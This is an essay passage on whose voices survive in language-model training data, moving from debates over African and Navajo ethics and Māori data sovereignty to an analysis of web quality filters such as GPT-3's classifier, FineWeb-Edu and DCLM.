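Tempels meant his book as a defence against Europeans who thought Africans incapable of reasoning. But he added that the Bantu could not set out their philosophy themselves. In his view, Europeans would tell them what their inmost idea of being was, and they would recognise themselves in the description. This looks like Smith's test, except that Tempels assumed the believers' agreement. The Martinican poet Aimé Césaire mocked the book in his *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950), suggesting that if the Bantu cared only about vital force, colonial employers could save on wages by respecting their ontology instead.

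Paulin Hountondji, a philosopher from Benin, made the most influential objection in *African Philosophy: Myth and Reality*, which first appeared in French in the 1970s. He called the work of Tempels and his successors "ethnophilosophy". He argued that they had assumed everyone in a traditional African society agrees, and had attributed to whole peoples a system that no member had ever stated or defended. In his view, the real author of "Bantu philosophy" was Tempels, who wrote for Europeans. Hountondji brought the same charge against African scholars, including the Rwandan priest Alexis Kagame, who had looked for a hidden philosophy in the grammar of his own language. By this argument, an insider could write the same kind of text about Africans for foreign readers as the missionary had.

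Hountondji defines African philosophy as what African authors write and themselves present as philosophy, arguing with one another in their own names. This makes authorship easy to check but ties philosophy to writing. The Kenyan philosopher Henry Odera Oruka objected to excluding people who could not write, and recorded village sages who criticised their neighbours' beliefs. Wikipedia requires published sources, which has a similar effect to Hountondji's definition, and a model trained on text inherits that effect from both.

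### Metz's principle and "The end of ubuntu"

Thaddeus Metz, an American philosopher who settled in South Africa, analysed *ubuntu* in *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007). He wanted a principle for African ethics comparable to the greatest-happiness principle in utilitarianism. He began with judgements that he considered more common in sub-Saharan Africa than in the West, such as that it is wrong to push a policy through over dissent instead of seeking consensus, to punish mainly for retribution, or to fail to marry and have children. He then compared several readings of *ubuntu* and kept the one that best explained such judgements. On this reading, an act is right insofar as it promotes shared identity among people, grounded in goodwill, and wrong insofar as it encourages division and ill will.

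Shared identity means thinking of oneself as part of a "we" and acting together, and goodwill means helping others for their own sake. Either can exist without the other. A company's employees may have a strong sense of "we" and still cheat their customers, and a rich donor may help strangers with whom he has no shared identity. Under this principle, the nephew in the Confucian dilemma would decide about the care home together with his mother and sister, and for his mother's good.

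Metz was constructing a theory and did not claim to report what Zulu or Tswana speakers would say. Mogobe Ramose, a South African philosopher who had written a book on *ubuntu*, answered him in the same year with *But Hans Kelsen Was Not Born in Africa*. The title refers to the Austrian jurist who derived each legal system from one basic norm, and Ramose objected to looking for such a norm in *ubuntu*. Ramose also includes the ancestors and those not yet born in the community, along with the living, while Metz's principle does not depend on ancestors, so that people who doubt their existence can accept it. Metz's principle would still require the two brothers in Serowe to make peace, but without their father as a party to it.

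In *The end of ubuntu* (2013), Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi rejected calls to return to *ubuntu*. They argued that South Africa's new black elite was promoting it to restore dignity and create a common identity, and that it had little to do with how most people lived. In their view, an ethic of this kind needs small, close communities whose members depend on one another, and South Africans in large, unequal cities no longer live that way.

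In *Just the beginning for ubuntu* (2014), Metz replied that people's failure to live by an ethic does not show that the ethic is wrong. He added that elites can promote a sound idea for selfish reasons, and that philosophers had only recently begun to work out what *ubuntu* implies for large modern states. This is a convincing defence of a moral theory, since Christian ethics doesn't become false when Christians are unkind. But it leaves open the factual half of the complaint, which is whether many people hold the *ubuntu* described in the journals. Gade's interviews address that question more directly than either article, and they suggest that some people do, while others use the word for something narrower and older.

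A rule for picking out insiders would work poorly in this debate. If it selected African authors, it would keep "The end of ubuntu", which argues that the tradition is finished, and drop Gade, who asked South Africans what they meant. If it counted long residence, it would admit Metz and might admit Tempels, who spent years among the Luba. Pronouns are less help than usual, since academic philosophers of every background write about "the African" or "sub-Saharan societies" in the third person. Ramose and Mokgoro are insiders on almost any definition, but as a philosopher addressing a journal and a judge addressing a court, they need to define *ubuntu*. A grandmother telling a child to share can say that he is not behaving like a person without explaining the term.

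## Navajo ethics: a philosopher's study, Navajo judges' accounts and knowledge kept unpublished

The American philosopher John Ladd interviewed Navajos through interpreters and published a book on Navajo ethics in 1957. In 1994 Robert Yazzie, then chief justice of the Navajo Nation, which covers parts of Arizona, New Mexico and Utah, published an article on Navajo ideas of justice. Like Justice Mokgoro, he was a judge who had to explain a moral tradition to people outside it. Readers of English can therefore compare an insider's account with an outsider's. Some Navajo teaching is in neither text because the people who hold it think it should not be published.

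### Ladd's interviews

*Navajo Morals and Myths, Ethics and Ethicists* (2015), an article on how scholars have studied Navajo morality, begins with a Western observer from more than a century ago. He recognised that Navajos had an effective morality, but found it expressed only in myths whose characters behave in contradictory ways.

In *The structure of a moral code*, Ladd (1957) looked for the Navajo moral code in the reasons people gave. He worked in the early 1950s around Ramah, New Mexico, where the Harvard anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn had long run research. He had only a handful of informants and relied most on one respected elder. He asked what a person ought to do and why, and studied what people said about conduct rather than how often they lived up to it. From their answers he worked out a few basic premises from which the rest of the code would follow logically.

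Ladd concluded that the reasons nearly always concerned the welfare of the person acting. A man should not steal, because the owner will find out and there will be trouble. He should help his neighbours, because he will need their help one day. Philosophers call such reasoning prudential and an ethic that rests on it egoistic. Ladd meant the word less harshly than it sounds. On his reading, Navajos thought that nobody prospers for long while the people around him suffer, so self-interest required a good deal of generosity.

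The publisher presented the book as the first systematic description of Navajo ethics. Ladd printed his complete field notes in an appendix, so readers can check his reconstruction against what his informants told him. A model trained on the whole book would also learn from what Navajos said about right and wrong, though in an interpreter's English.

The views of one elder and a few neighbours are weak evidence of the ethics of tens of thousands of people. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objected to studies of this kind because members of every society argue about its morals, an objection similar to Hountondji's against Tempels. The anthropologist Gary Witherspoon, who spoke Navajo, gave a different picture in *Navajo Kinship and Marriage* (1975). He described relatives as people who give one another what they need, as a mother gives to her child,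 without keeping count of what they get back.

Ladd's questions may also have shaped the answers. Yazzie reports that Mary White Shirley, a Navajo lawyer, complained to a non-Navajo colleague that white Americans "always have reasons for everything", when some things just are. If a philosopher keeps asking a man why he shouldn't steal, the man will eventually mention trouble, even if he would never have stolen anyway.

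### What is owed after an injury

Suppose a young man near Ramah backs his pickup into an older neighbour and breaks her hip, and she can't look after her sheep all winter. In Ladd's reconstruction, he has good reasons to pay her. If he doesn't, her family will stay angry, people will talk, and nobody will help him when his own truck is in a ditch.

In *Life Comes from It*, Yazzie (1994) begins with the injured person, who can demand *nalyeeh*, which means that others must make her whole so that no hard feelings remain. It doesn't matter whether the person who hurt her was careless. She wants the pain to stop and other people to acknowledge it. Her feelings and the other person's ability to pay matter more than an exact measure of her losses. That person's relatives share the duty to compensate her, and her own relatives are entitled to benefit from the compensation.

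The two families would talk it out at a gathering that opens with a prayer and often a meal. Anyone affected by the injury may come and speak, and relatives can speak for someone too frightened or ashamed to do so. Nobody rules on whose version is true, and they keep talking until they agree on a plan. The Navajo courts created a Peacemaker Court in 1982 so that judges could send disputes to gatherings like this, guided by a *naat'aanii*, someone the community has chosen for wisdom and good character.

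In Ramah, where Ladd had done his interviews, Judge Irene Toledo sent the court a case in which a man denied that he was a child's father. Both families attended and knew all about the relationship, so he admitted that he was the father. He had no money for child support, and Toledo saw that he could supply things like firewood instead.

The two accounts have more in common than this suggests. Yazzie lists teachings that Navajos hear from childhood, among them that poverty will destroy a person who isn't diligent, that harm comes back on whoever does it, and that people who act as if they had no relatives may end up with none. These are prudential reasons, and Yazzie, a Navajo chief justice, offers them without a philosopher pressing him, so the prudential reasoning Ladd heard was a real part of Navajo moral teaching.

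Ladd and Yazzie disagree about the basis of Navajo ethics. Yazzie traces law, *beehaz'aanii*, to the Holy People, the spirit beings who took part in the creation. He says people must respect one another because the Holy People created them. They should also treat everyone as a relative, with the feeling of solidarity that Navajos call *k'e*. So if Yazzie sees a hungry person, he says he has to help, whoever is responsible for the hunger. In Ladd's account, a prudent Navajo would need something to gain or fear before helping. He might have such a reason, since Yazzie himself cites a study by Kluckhohn that connects beliefs about witchcraft with sharing.

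The young man would know from Ladd's premises alone why he ought to pay, but not that his uncles owe money too or how the families settle the amount. Yazzie explains both but says little about Navajos who disagree with him. He was also arguing for extending peacemaking, which then had 210 peacemakers, to every Navajo community. He adapted the article from talks to non-Navajo lawyers and judges, and after one talk a listener wrote that he was "bashing Anglo justice systems again". Yazzie mentions only briefly that coercion or trickery can spoil an agreement. The American law professor Donna Coker, who studied peacemaking in cases of domestic violence, gave the problem more attention in 1999. She warned that battered women could be pressured to take part and that the process could give an apology too much weight.

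Yazzie's account is also partly non-Navajo in origin. He takes his main contrast, between "vertical" courts and "horizontal" peacemaking, from the American political scientist Michael Barkun. He had attended a federal boarding school that he calls destructive of Navajo culture. He says that Navajo judges had only recently begun to put their thinking on paper and in English. He calls what he passes on "paper knowledge" and contrasts it with his elders' much larger knowledge. Witmer reports in *Making Peace, the Navajo Way* that Yazzie urged people at tribal colleges to talk to their own elders.

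Other web pages also refer to both works. The University of New Mexico offers Yazzie's article free, but a reader may instead find the page for a Cambridge collection that reprints it. The publisher's summary on that page uses the phrase "Indian conceptions of law", which extends a Navajo judge's account to hundreds of other peoples. A University of New Mexico website about Tony Hillerman, a non-Navajo writer of detective novels about Navajo police, lists Ladd's book among its references. As with Legge, a model could learn Ladd's interpretation from later writers.

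### Teachings with a season or a keeper

Navajo elders would break their tradition's own rules if they published some of what they know, which limits how much a developer could teach a model about Navajo ethics by asking them to publish more. The Coyote stories teach children how to behave and how not to, and many Navajos tell them only in winter. The singers who lead healing ceremonies teach the songs and prayers to apprentices, for use in those ceremonies. Yazzie says that prayers and ceremonies state the precepts of *beehaz'aanii*, but he doesn't print any of the prayers.

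Elsewhere, restrictions on sharing knowledge depend on kinship. In *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, Kukutai (2024) explains that Māori widely consider *whakapapa* (genealogy) to be *tapu* (sacred). It connects people with their ancestors and with particular mountains and rivers. The Māori company Āhau makes an app that lets families record their genealogies, encrypted on their own devices or on a computer that their kin group runs.

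The American folklorist Barre Toelken began taping the Navajo storyteller Hugh Yellowman and his family in the 1960s. The stories were meant to be told only in winter, and after Yellowman's death Toelken couldn't guarantee that nobody would play the tapes at other times of year. In the 1990s he sent them to Yellowman's widow, knowing that the family might destroy them. The translations he had already published stayed in libraries. Someone could accept those translations as accurate and still object to where and when people could read them. Web pages raise the same problem because strangers can read them in any season.

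The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network of Indigenous researchers, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019 to guide people who hold such material. Scientists already had the FAIR principles, under which others should be able to find, access, combine and reuse data, but these don't cover who benefits from the reuse.

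For the Yellowman tapes, collective benefit would mean that the family and other Navajos gain from any use of them. Authority to control would let Navajos decide who may hear them and when. Responsibility would require an archive to show how its use of the tapes supports the community, and ethics would put the community's rights and wellbeing first at every stage, including in uses that nobody foresaw when Toelken made the recordings. These principles are not law, and they don't settle whether the widow, the singers or the Navajo Nation should decide. The Māori scholar Karaitiana Taiuru questions whether "Māori data" is a suitable term, because before colonisation people identified themselves mainly by descent, for instance from the sky father and the earth mother.

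### Te Hiku Media and its licence

Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster in Kaitaia in the far north of New Zealand, has built technology under rules of this kind. It belongs to five Māori tribes and has broadcast in Māori since 1990. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) describes an archive of interviews with elders, community meetings and openings of ancestral houses. Much of this is vernacular speech by practitioners, which web collections lack.

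About 84% of the tribes' members live outside the region, so the broadcaster wanted to put the archive online. MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) reports that the broadcaster's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, first got permission from the local tribes. He and Keoni Mahelona, a Native Hawaiian who is now the broadcaster's chief technology officer, built their own site because they didn't want to give Facebook or YouTube rights over the recordings.

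Transcribing thousands of hours of recordings by hand was slow, so in 2018 Te Hiku Media began using public funding to teach computers to recognise Māori speech. This required recordings matched to text, which it asked Māori speakers to supply through an app. According to The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, they supplied hundreds of hours within ten days. Te Hiku Media then built a transcription tool called Kaituhi, a synthetic Māori voice, and a pronunciation app called Rongo. In 2024 Scoop reported 92% accuracy for these tools, which it called the best in the world, but it gave no comparison that would let readers check this.

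Te Hiku Media releases its data and tools under a *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence. Under the licence, it looks after the recordings according to Māori custom without owning them, and any benefit must go back to the people the recordings came from. It decided against ordinary open-source release because it believed that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open code, while large companies have plenty.

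According to Kukutai, anyone who wants to use the software behind Rongo must sign a binding agreement not to use it for surveillance or tracking, for mining Māori data, or for building collections of Māori text or speech. The last term rules out using the software to prepare training data for a rival model. Te Hiku Media accepts similar limits itself. The public broadcaster RNZ (2024) gave it access to old recordings on the condition that nobody would make money from them or reuse them beyond what the two had agreed.

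Te Hiku Media's leaders stated their position several times in 2025. In June The Spinoff reported that Te Hiku's models used only speech given with full consent, about 1,000 hours of it, and that contributors kept ownership. According to the summary of Something for the People's December interview with Jones, *Peter-Lucas Jones* (2025), technology can "empower, not erase, indigenous knowledge if we control it". So the leaders favour AI, and they work with other Indigenous peoples in the Pacific and North America. They object to large developers taking Māori speech and selling products made from it back to Māori.

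In New Zealand, Te Taka Keegan, co-director of the University of Waikato's AI Institute, accepted unrestricted money from Google to build a synthetic voice in a regional dialect. But he said in *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) that Māori language and knowledge were too important to hand over. In May 2026 the tribal data trust Te Kāhui Raraunga launched a storage network for tribes and other Māori groups, where each group alone holds the keys to decrypt the data it stores.

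The licence binds only companies that sign it. The Japan Times (2023) reported that OpenAI had trained Whisper, its speech recognition system, on web audio that included 1,381 hours of Māori. That is more than Te Hiku Media's 1,000 hours, and OpenAI didn't have to ask any tribe for it.

### Withholding when others have already published

Ladd's book and Toelken's translations will stay in circulation whatever Navajos decide now. If practitioners withhold their own accounts, an even larger share of what a model learns about them will come from outsiders. In the invented example of a pipeline that kept 2 million tokens by practitioners and 9 million by outsiders, withholding half of the practitioners' tokens would cut their share from 18% to 10%.

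Some of the arguments for publishing come from practitioners. Yazzie believes that knowledge is a form of wealth and that Navajo justice therefore requires people who have it to share it. He tells his readers that their interest makes them like relatives. Te Hiku Media warns that keeping knowledge from researchers may also keep it from the community's own members, so that the next generation never learns it. In the Otago Daily Times' *Commission calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti focus to AI*, Sophie Bradwell-Pollack, an adviser at New Zealand's Human Rights Commission, says one of the risks of AI is that some communities are "just not there" in the training data.

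One reason to withhold knowledge is that practitioners who supply text don't control what a developer does with it. Sakura Kawakami Potaka-Dewes, who has written a book on Indigenous governance of AI, told Te Ao Māori News that large companies reduce the tribes' dialects to one standard Māori (*Rangatahi voices at the forefront of Aotearoa’s first Indigenous Tech Summit*, 2026). Supplying more recordings might not stop that. Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, expects companies to charge Māori for information about their own genealogy (*Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, Te Ao Māori News, 2026).

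Even without AI, some Native Americans had bad experiences sharing their methods. James Zion, a lawyer who worked with Yazzie, says he and Yazzie made a point of telling non-Indians at restorative justice conferences that they were appropriating Indian methods. He recalls that at a conference the US Justice Department sponsored in Albuquerque in 1997, Indians were angry about how it had dealt with their contribution.

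Erena Mikaere of Te Kāhui Raraunga told RNZ that large models already answer questions about the Māori world with things that aren't necessarily true (*Māori-owned data storage network hailed as a significant step towards data sovereignty*, 2026). Someone who favours publishing would see this as a reason to give the models better text, but Mikaere concludes that Māori should first control the storage and governance of their data.

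The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they are often talking about different material. Taiuru has built this distinction into a specification for developers with 80 mandatory requirements, which he presented in Wellington in November 2026. According to Te Ao Māori News' *New Māori data sovereignty framework aims to protect data in AI systems* (2026), the specification sorts data into three classes. *Noa* data may go into an AI system, and *tapu* data may go in only after the developer has consulted the data's guardians. *Rāhui* data is too sacred for any AI system and has to stay offline.

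By this scheme, most of the advice Yazzie prints would presumably be *noa*. Withholding that kind of teaching protects very little and leaves Ladd's as the main published account. A fairer balance of training data doesn't justify publishing a healing prayer, though, because that would break the rule that makes it a prayer. The hard cases include the Coyote stories, which outsiders have already printed and which Navajos tell their children every winter.

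A community can publish its terms for such material without publishing the teaching itself. The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have attached digital labels to the Library of Congress's 1890 wax cylinder recordings of their people. Visitors can read on such labels where material comes from and how the community wants others to treat it. Kukutai says the labels have no legal force but help institutions that want to do the right thing. The label also has to reach the developer, who could easily lose it by stripping pages down to their main text, much as the makers of the Bible corpus stripped out footnotes.

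## Quality filters: from likeness to Wikipedia to educational value

A community's label on a story or recording can reach a model only if the page with the label passes the developers' quality filter. Early filters compared each page with a reference corpus of text that the developers considered good, usually including Wikipedia. Later filters estimate how useful a page would be in a classroom, or how closely it resembles a chatbot's answers. Any of these standards could remove practitioners' writing more often than outsiders' descriptions of the same tradition. However, few researchers have measured what filters remove, and some of their results suggest the opposite.

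### How OpenAI filtered the web for GPT-3

OpenAI took most of GPT-3's training text from Common Crawl, but its researchers had found that raw or lightly filtered web text was worse than carefully curated collections. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that they filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text from 2016 to 2019 down to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. The filter scored pages by their similarity to reference corpora.

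In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested this filter by rebuilding it from OpenAI's description. Their examples of good text were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, the Books3 collection of digitized books, and OpenWebText, an open imitation of OpenAI's collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For contrast, they used 240 million words from a random sample of Common Crawl.

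A program then counts the words and short phrases on each page and gives every one of them a weight. The page's score is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)),

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the counts, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights until pages from the reference corpora score close to 1 and pages from the random sample score close to 0. If "according to" is more common in newspapers and encyclopedias than on the web as a whole, it gets a positive weight and raises the score of every page that contains it. If a preacher's "brothers and sisters" is rarer in the reference corpora than elsewhere, it gets a negative weight. On text held back from training, the rebuilt filter told the two groups apart 92% of the time.

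The random sample serves as the example of poor text, though no one reads its pages to judge whether they are bad, and it contains sermons and family advice as well as spam. The program therefore learns to give all of these low scores unless they read like the reference corpora. A developer can then set a cut-off or, as OpenAI did, keep pages at random with a probability that depends on the score, so that some low-scoring pages still get in.

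The choice of reference corpora matters a great deal in this method, and Gururangan and colleagues looked at who wrote them. The BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most pages to OpenWebText, and 1% of its sites supplied 75% of its documents. The ten people whom English Wikipedia mentions most are seven American presidents, two prominent figures in Christianity and Queen Victoria. The most common authors in Books3 are American and British writers, especially of romances, mysteries and children's books, though it also contains books by believers. In such a sample, text about Islam or Yoruba religion would come largely from reporters and encyclopedists.

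OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on the reference corpora themselves and repeated some of them:

| Source | Tokens available | Share of training text | Passes during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 |
| First book collection | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 |
| Second book collection | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

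Each Wikipedia article appeared in training 3.4 times on average, while a web page that had passed the filter had less than an even chance of appearing once. A Wikipedia token was therefore used nearly eight times as often as a token from the filtered web pages. The researchers chose this deliberately, accepting that the model might memorise a little of the repeated text in return for better training text overall.

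Even so, Wikipedia made up only 3% of GPT-3's training mix, so the repetition can't have mattered much for Christianity, which has millions of web pages. It would matter more for *omoluabi*, where a few encyclopedia articles could be much of what is available in English.

### A test on student newspapers

Most web pages carry no reliable information about who wrote them, so Gururangan and colleagues ran the rebuilt filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, which they could match to census data by postcode. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. For example, a doubling of local house prices was associated with a rise of one point on a 100-point scale. Together, these factors explained about 14% of the variation between schools.

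Their analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces is more relevant to moral writing. Other things being equal, pieces that contained "I", "we", "you" or a related pronoun scored 5 points lower than pieces that didn't. Subject had a much larger effect. Pieces about Donald Trump and elections scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, while pieces about Christmas and other holidays scored about 6 points lower. Doubling a piece's length added 9 points.

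Wilfred Cantwell Smith used the same pronouns to tell whether a text was written from inside a religion or about it. The aunt who tells her nephew to bring his mother home has to say "you", while an encyclopedia entry on filial piety contains no first or second person. If the result carries over to religious and family writing, the filter gives the entry a small advantage for its grammar alone. A short piece of advice could not make up the difference, but a long sermon easily could, because it gains more from a doubling in length than it loses for its pronouns.

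Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with people's judgements of quality. The scores were no higher for news outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable than for unreliable ones. In essays for an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did. Essays about misleading advertisements scored much higher than essays about travelling in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored below prizewinning fiction and non-fiction, and even below amateur fan fiction. Hymns and prayers share many features with poetry, so they would probably score poorly too.

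But American teenagers' newspapers are a long way from devotional text, and nobody in this study scored a sermon or a fatwa.

### Church websites in AboutMe

Many websites have an "about" page where the owners describe themselves. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million English-language sites with such a page from 24 Common Crawl snapshots. They sorted the sites into 50 groups by the vocabulary of their about pages, then ran ten filters on one other page chosen at random from each site. Five of the filters measured likeness to a reference corpus, one applied fixed rules, and four checked whether the page was in English.

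The most typical words in one of the 50 groups were "god" and "church". These words come from the site owners' descriptions of themselves, so churches and individual believers presumably run most of the sites in the group. The group is therefore better evidence about practitioners than a topic label, which would also cover a journalist's article on the Vatican.

The group made up 1.7% of all pages. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages, its share rose to 3.3% under a filter that measures how predictable a page is to a model trained on Wikipedia, and to 2.4% under a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites. These filters kept 19% and 14% of the group's pages, respectively, compared with 10% of all pages. Under the other three reference-corpus filters, including the copy of GPT-3's, the group was neither among the ten that fared best nor among the ten that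 fared worst. These results contradict the simple account that a preference for Wikipedia removes believers' own writing.

The way the most favourable filter works helps explain them. It uses perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the average loss in the formula for pretraining, here calculated for a simple model trained on Wikipedia that predicts each word from the previous four. A page has low perplexity if its words follow one another much as they do in Wikipedia. Lists of product names do badly, and this filter put more than a fifth of the pages from fashion sites and online shops in its worst tenth. Its scores across the 50 groups closely matched those of a program that checks for English, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but the correlation with a classifier also trained on Wikipedia was only 0.38. The perplexity filter therefore seems to favour ordinary English sentences, which churches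 write plenty of, more than encyclopedic content.

Advice within families may score lower on these filters. When Lucy and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages under the Wikipedia classifier, they lost 20% of the pages by people who call themselves "momma" and 19% of those by people who call themselves "mama". Yet every reference-corpus filter scored individuals' pages higher on average than organisations' pages. This surprised the researchers, who had expected professional editing to raise organisations' scores.

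The label "god, church" also suggests that the group is largely Christian. A mosque that writes about Allah and its Friday school may be grouped with community associations instead, and Lucy and colleagues give no separate figures for mosques, synagogues or temples. A commonly used language filter kept Christians, Catholics, missionaries and youth pastors at unusually high rates, but no imam, rabbi or monk appears in the paper's lists of the self-described roles that each filter keeps and removes most often.

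The language filters could harm some practitioners more than the quality filters do. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English-language page associated with East Asia as one associated with northern Europe. The researchers found that such filters have trouble with unfamiliar names and with pages that mix languages or print a text in several. A filter might therefore remove a page from a Sikh temple in Delhi that gives each verse in Punjabi before explaining it in English. An encyclopedia entry describing the verse entirely in English would not have this problem.

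### Rating pages for the classroom

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Hugging Face rated web pages by their usefulness for teaching instead of their likeness to a reference corpus. They used Meta's language model Llama 3 to rate 460,000 pages for educational quality from 0 to 5. They instructed it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge because otherwise it might have favoured highly technical pages.

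Running a large model over the whole web would have cost too much, so Penedo and colleagues trained a much smaller program on 410,000 of the ratings and checked it against the other 50,000. The program turns a page into a list of numbers that represent its content and predicts the rating from them. They ran it over FineWeb, their collection of 15 trillion tokens of English web text, and kept the pages it rated 3 or higher. The result, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens, just under 9% of the original.

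Under this standard, a page doesn't have to sound like Wikipedia to rate highly. A rabbi's step-by-step explanation of the rules of Passover could get a high rating, and so could a Sunday school lesson. But a prayer isn't meant to inform a pupil, and the aunt's instructions about her sister's weekends would be of little use in class. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, while models trained on the unfiltered FineWeb were better at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English.

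FineWeb's filters would remove some devotional text before the educational rating. Its developers apply rules against repetition that Google DeepMind devised for an earlier model, Gopher. One of these rules, as listed by Lucy and colleagues, removes a page if any run of four words accounts for more than 16% of its characters. In the King James translation of Psalm 136, every verse ends "for his mercy endureth for ever", and the words "for his mercy endureth" make up about 30% of the psalm, so a page containing only the psalm would fail. Surah 55 of the Qur'an, which repeats one question 31 times, would probably fail as well. FineWeb also drops pages on which duplicated lines make up at least a tenth of the characters, as they would in many hymns with a chorus. The rules are meant to catch menus and machine-made junk, and they treat Christian and Muslim refrains alike, but they are less likely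 to remove encyclopedia articles, which seldom contain refrains.

DCLM (DataComp for Language Models), a joint research project for comparing ways of selecting training text, returned to comparing pages with a reference corpus, but used different reference texts. Its filter scores pages by their single words and pairs of words, much as GPT-3's did. The reference texts are mostly conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4, and most of the rest come from a Reddit forum where people explain things to beginners. Because a chatbot's answers address the user as "you", this filter might score direct advice higher than a filter trained on newspapers and Wikipedia would.

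### What the newer filters keep

Wettig and colleagues applied both filters to their cleaned sample of Common Crawl and measured how the mix of topics and formats changed. These are the results for the categories that matter most here, as shares of all tokens:

| Category | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu's filter | After DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion (topic) | 4.8% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
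| Social life (topic) | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Knowledge articles (format) | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing (format) | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Personal blogs (format) | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections (format) | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| News articles (format) | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Spam and advertising (format) | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters both raise the share of knowledge articles and academic writing, the formats most likely to contain second-hand accounts of a tradition. FineWeb-Edu's filter cuts the share of personal blogs by nearly a third and that of comment sections by nearly half, while DCLM's raises the share of each. Both filters reduce the share of news, which supplies much of what outsiders write about Islam.

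Wettig and colleagues kept about 30 billion of 200 billion tokens, or 15%, with each filter, so these shares can be converted into survival rates. FineWeb-Edu's filter kept roughly 63% of the knowledge articles, 25% of the text on religion, 11% of the personal blogs and only about 4% of the text on social life, the category that includes advice like the aunt's. DCLM's filter kept about 29% of the knowledge articles, 18% of the text on religion, 17% of the blogs and 14% of the text on social life.

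Encyclopedia entries and theology papers probably do not fully explain why religion gained under FineWeb-Edu's filter. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are nearly independent, so knowledge articles and academic writing probably make up about 6% of the text on religion, as they do of the whole sample. Even if the filter had kept all of them, they would account for only about a quarter of the religious text that survived. The rest must come from other formats, such as essays, tutorials, blogs and transcripts.

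Believers may well have written much of this remaining text. If so, FineWeb-Edu would favour practitioners who explain their religion over those who pray, console or scold. A model trained on it could learn a good deal about fasting from Muslims themselves but have few examples of them quarrelling with a brother over who will cook for their father during Ramadan. Wettig and colleagues' labels can't confirm this.

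### Filters in more recent datasets

Developers have since combined these methods. For Nemotron-CC, a dataset released in December 2024, Nvidia scored each English page with several classifiers, some for educational value and one of DCLM's type, and used the highest score. A page can therefore score well either for educational value or for resembling a chatbot's explanation. Nvidia also had a language model rewrite pages that scored low. For its Olmo 3 models of November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI sorted web pages by the same topics as Wettig and colleagues, scored them for quality, dropped the worst and repeated the best several times. GPT-3's developers had repeated a whole source, whereas the Allen Institute chose which pages to repeat by their scores. A small difference in scores can therefore affect how much a page influences the model, as well as whether it is included.

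Developers also filter pages in other languages for quality, as JoyAI-LLM Flash's developers did with Chinese pages in 2026. FineWeb2, which depends on the Bible for many of its smaller languages, filters pages with rules adjusted for each language. It also repeats some pages, partly according to how many copies the crawl contained, which may make prayers that believers copy from site to site more common in the data. In 2025 Bettina Messmer, Vinko Sabolčec and Martin Jaggi, of the Swiss university EPFL, trained classifiers for 20 of FineWeb2's languages, including Arabic, Persian, Turkish, Indonesian and Chinese. Their examples of good text included exam questions, and instructions and answers written to train AI assistants. They kept the highest-scoring tenth of the pages in each language.

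Because of this selection, text in a community's own language may not correct what outsiders say in English. An Arabic sermon or a Chinese family's argument about a care home has to compete for selection with pages that resemble exam material, and the family's argument may not be on the open web at all. The model may learn the textbook version of Confucian ethics from Chinese text and the encyclopedic version from English text.

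### Ten thousand invented pages

When developers also repeat encyclopedic pages in training, unequal survival rates have a larger effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the web holds 10,000 pages of equal length about one tradition. Practitioners wrote 7,000 of them as devotional text, and outsiders wrote the other 3,000 as encyclopedic text. A filter keeps 5% of the devotional pages and 40% of the encyclopedic ones:

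| Stage | Devotional pages | Encyclopedic pages | Practitioners' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the web | 7,000 | 3,000 | 70% |
| After the filter | 350 | 1,200 | 23% |
| After three passes over the encyclopedic pages | 350 | 3,600 | 9% |

Practitioners' pages initially outnumber encyclopedic pages 7 to 3. The filter keeps encyclopedic pages eight times as often, which makes the ratio 7 to 24, and three passes over the encyclopedic pages make it 7 to 72. Because these effects multiply, two preferences that a developer wouldn't think extreme can together have as much effect as one very strong preference.

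A count by topic would not show the change, because the filter keeps 1,550 of the 10,000 pages (15.5%), about the same share as the 15% that Wettig and colleagues kept of their whole sample.

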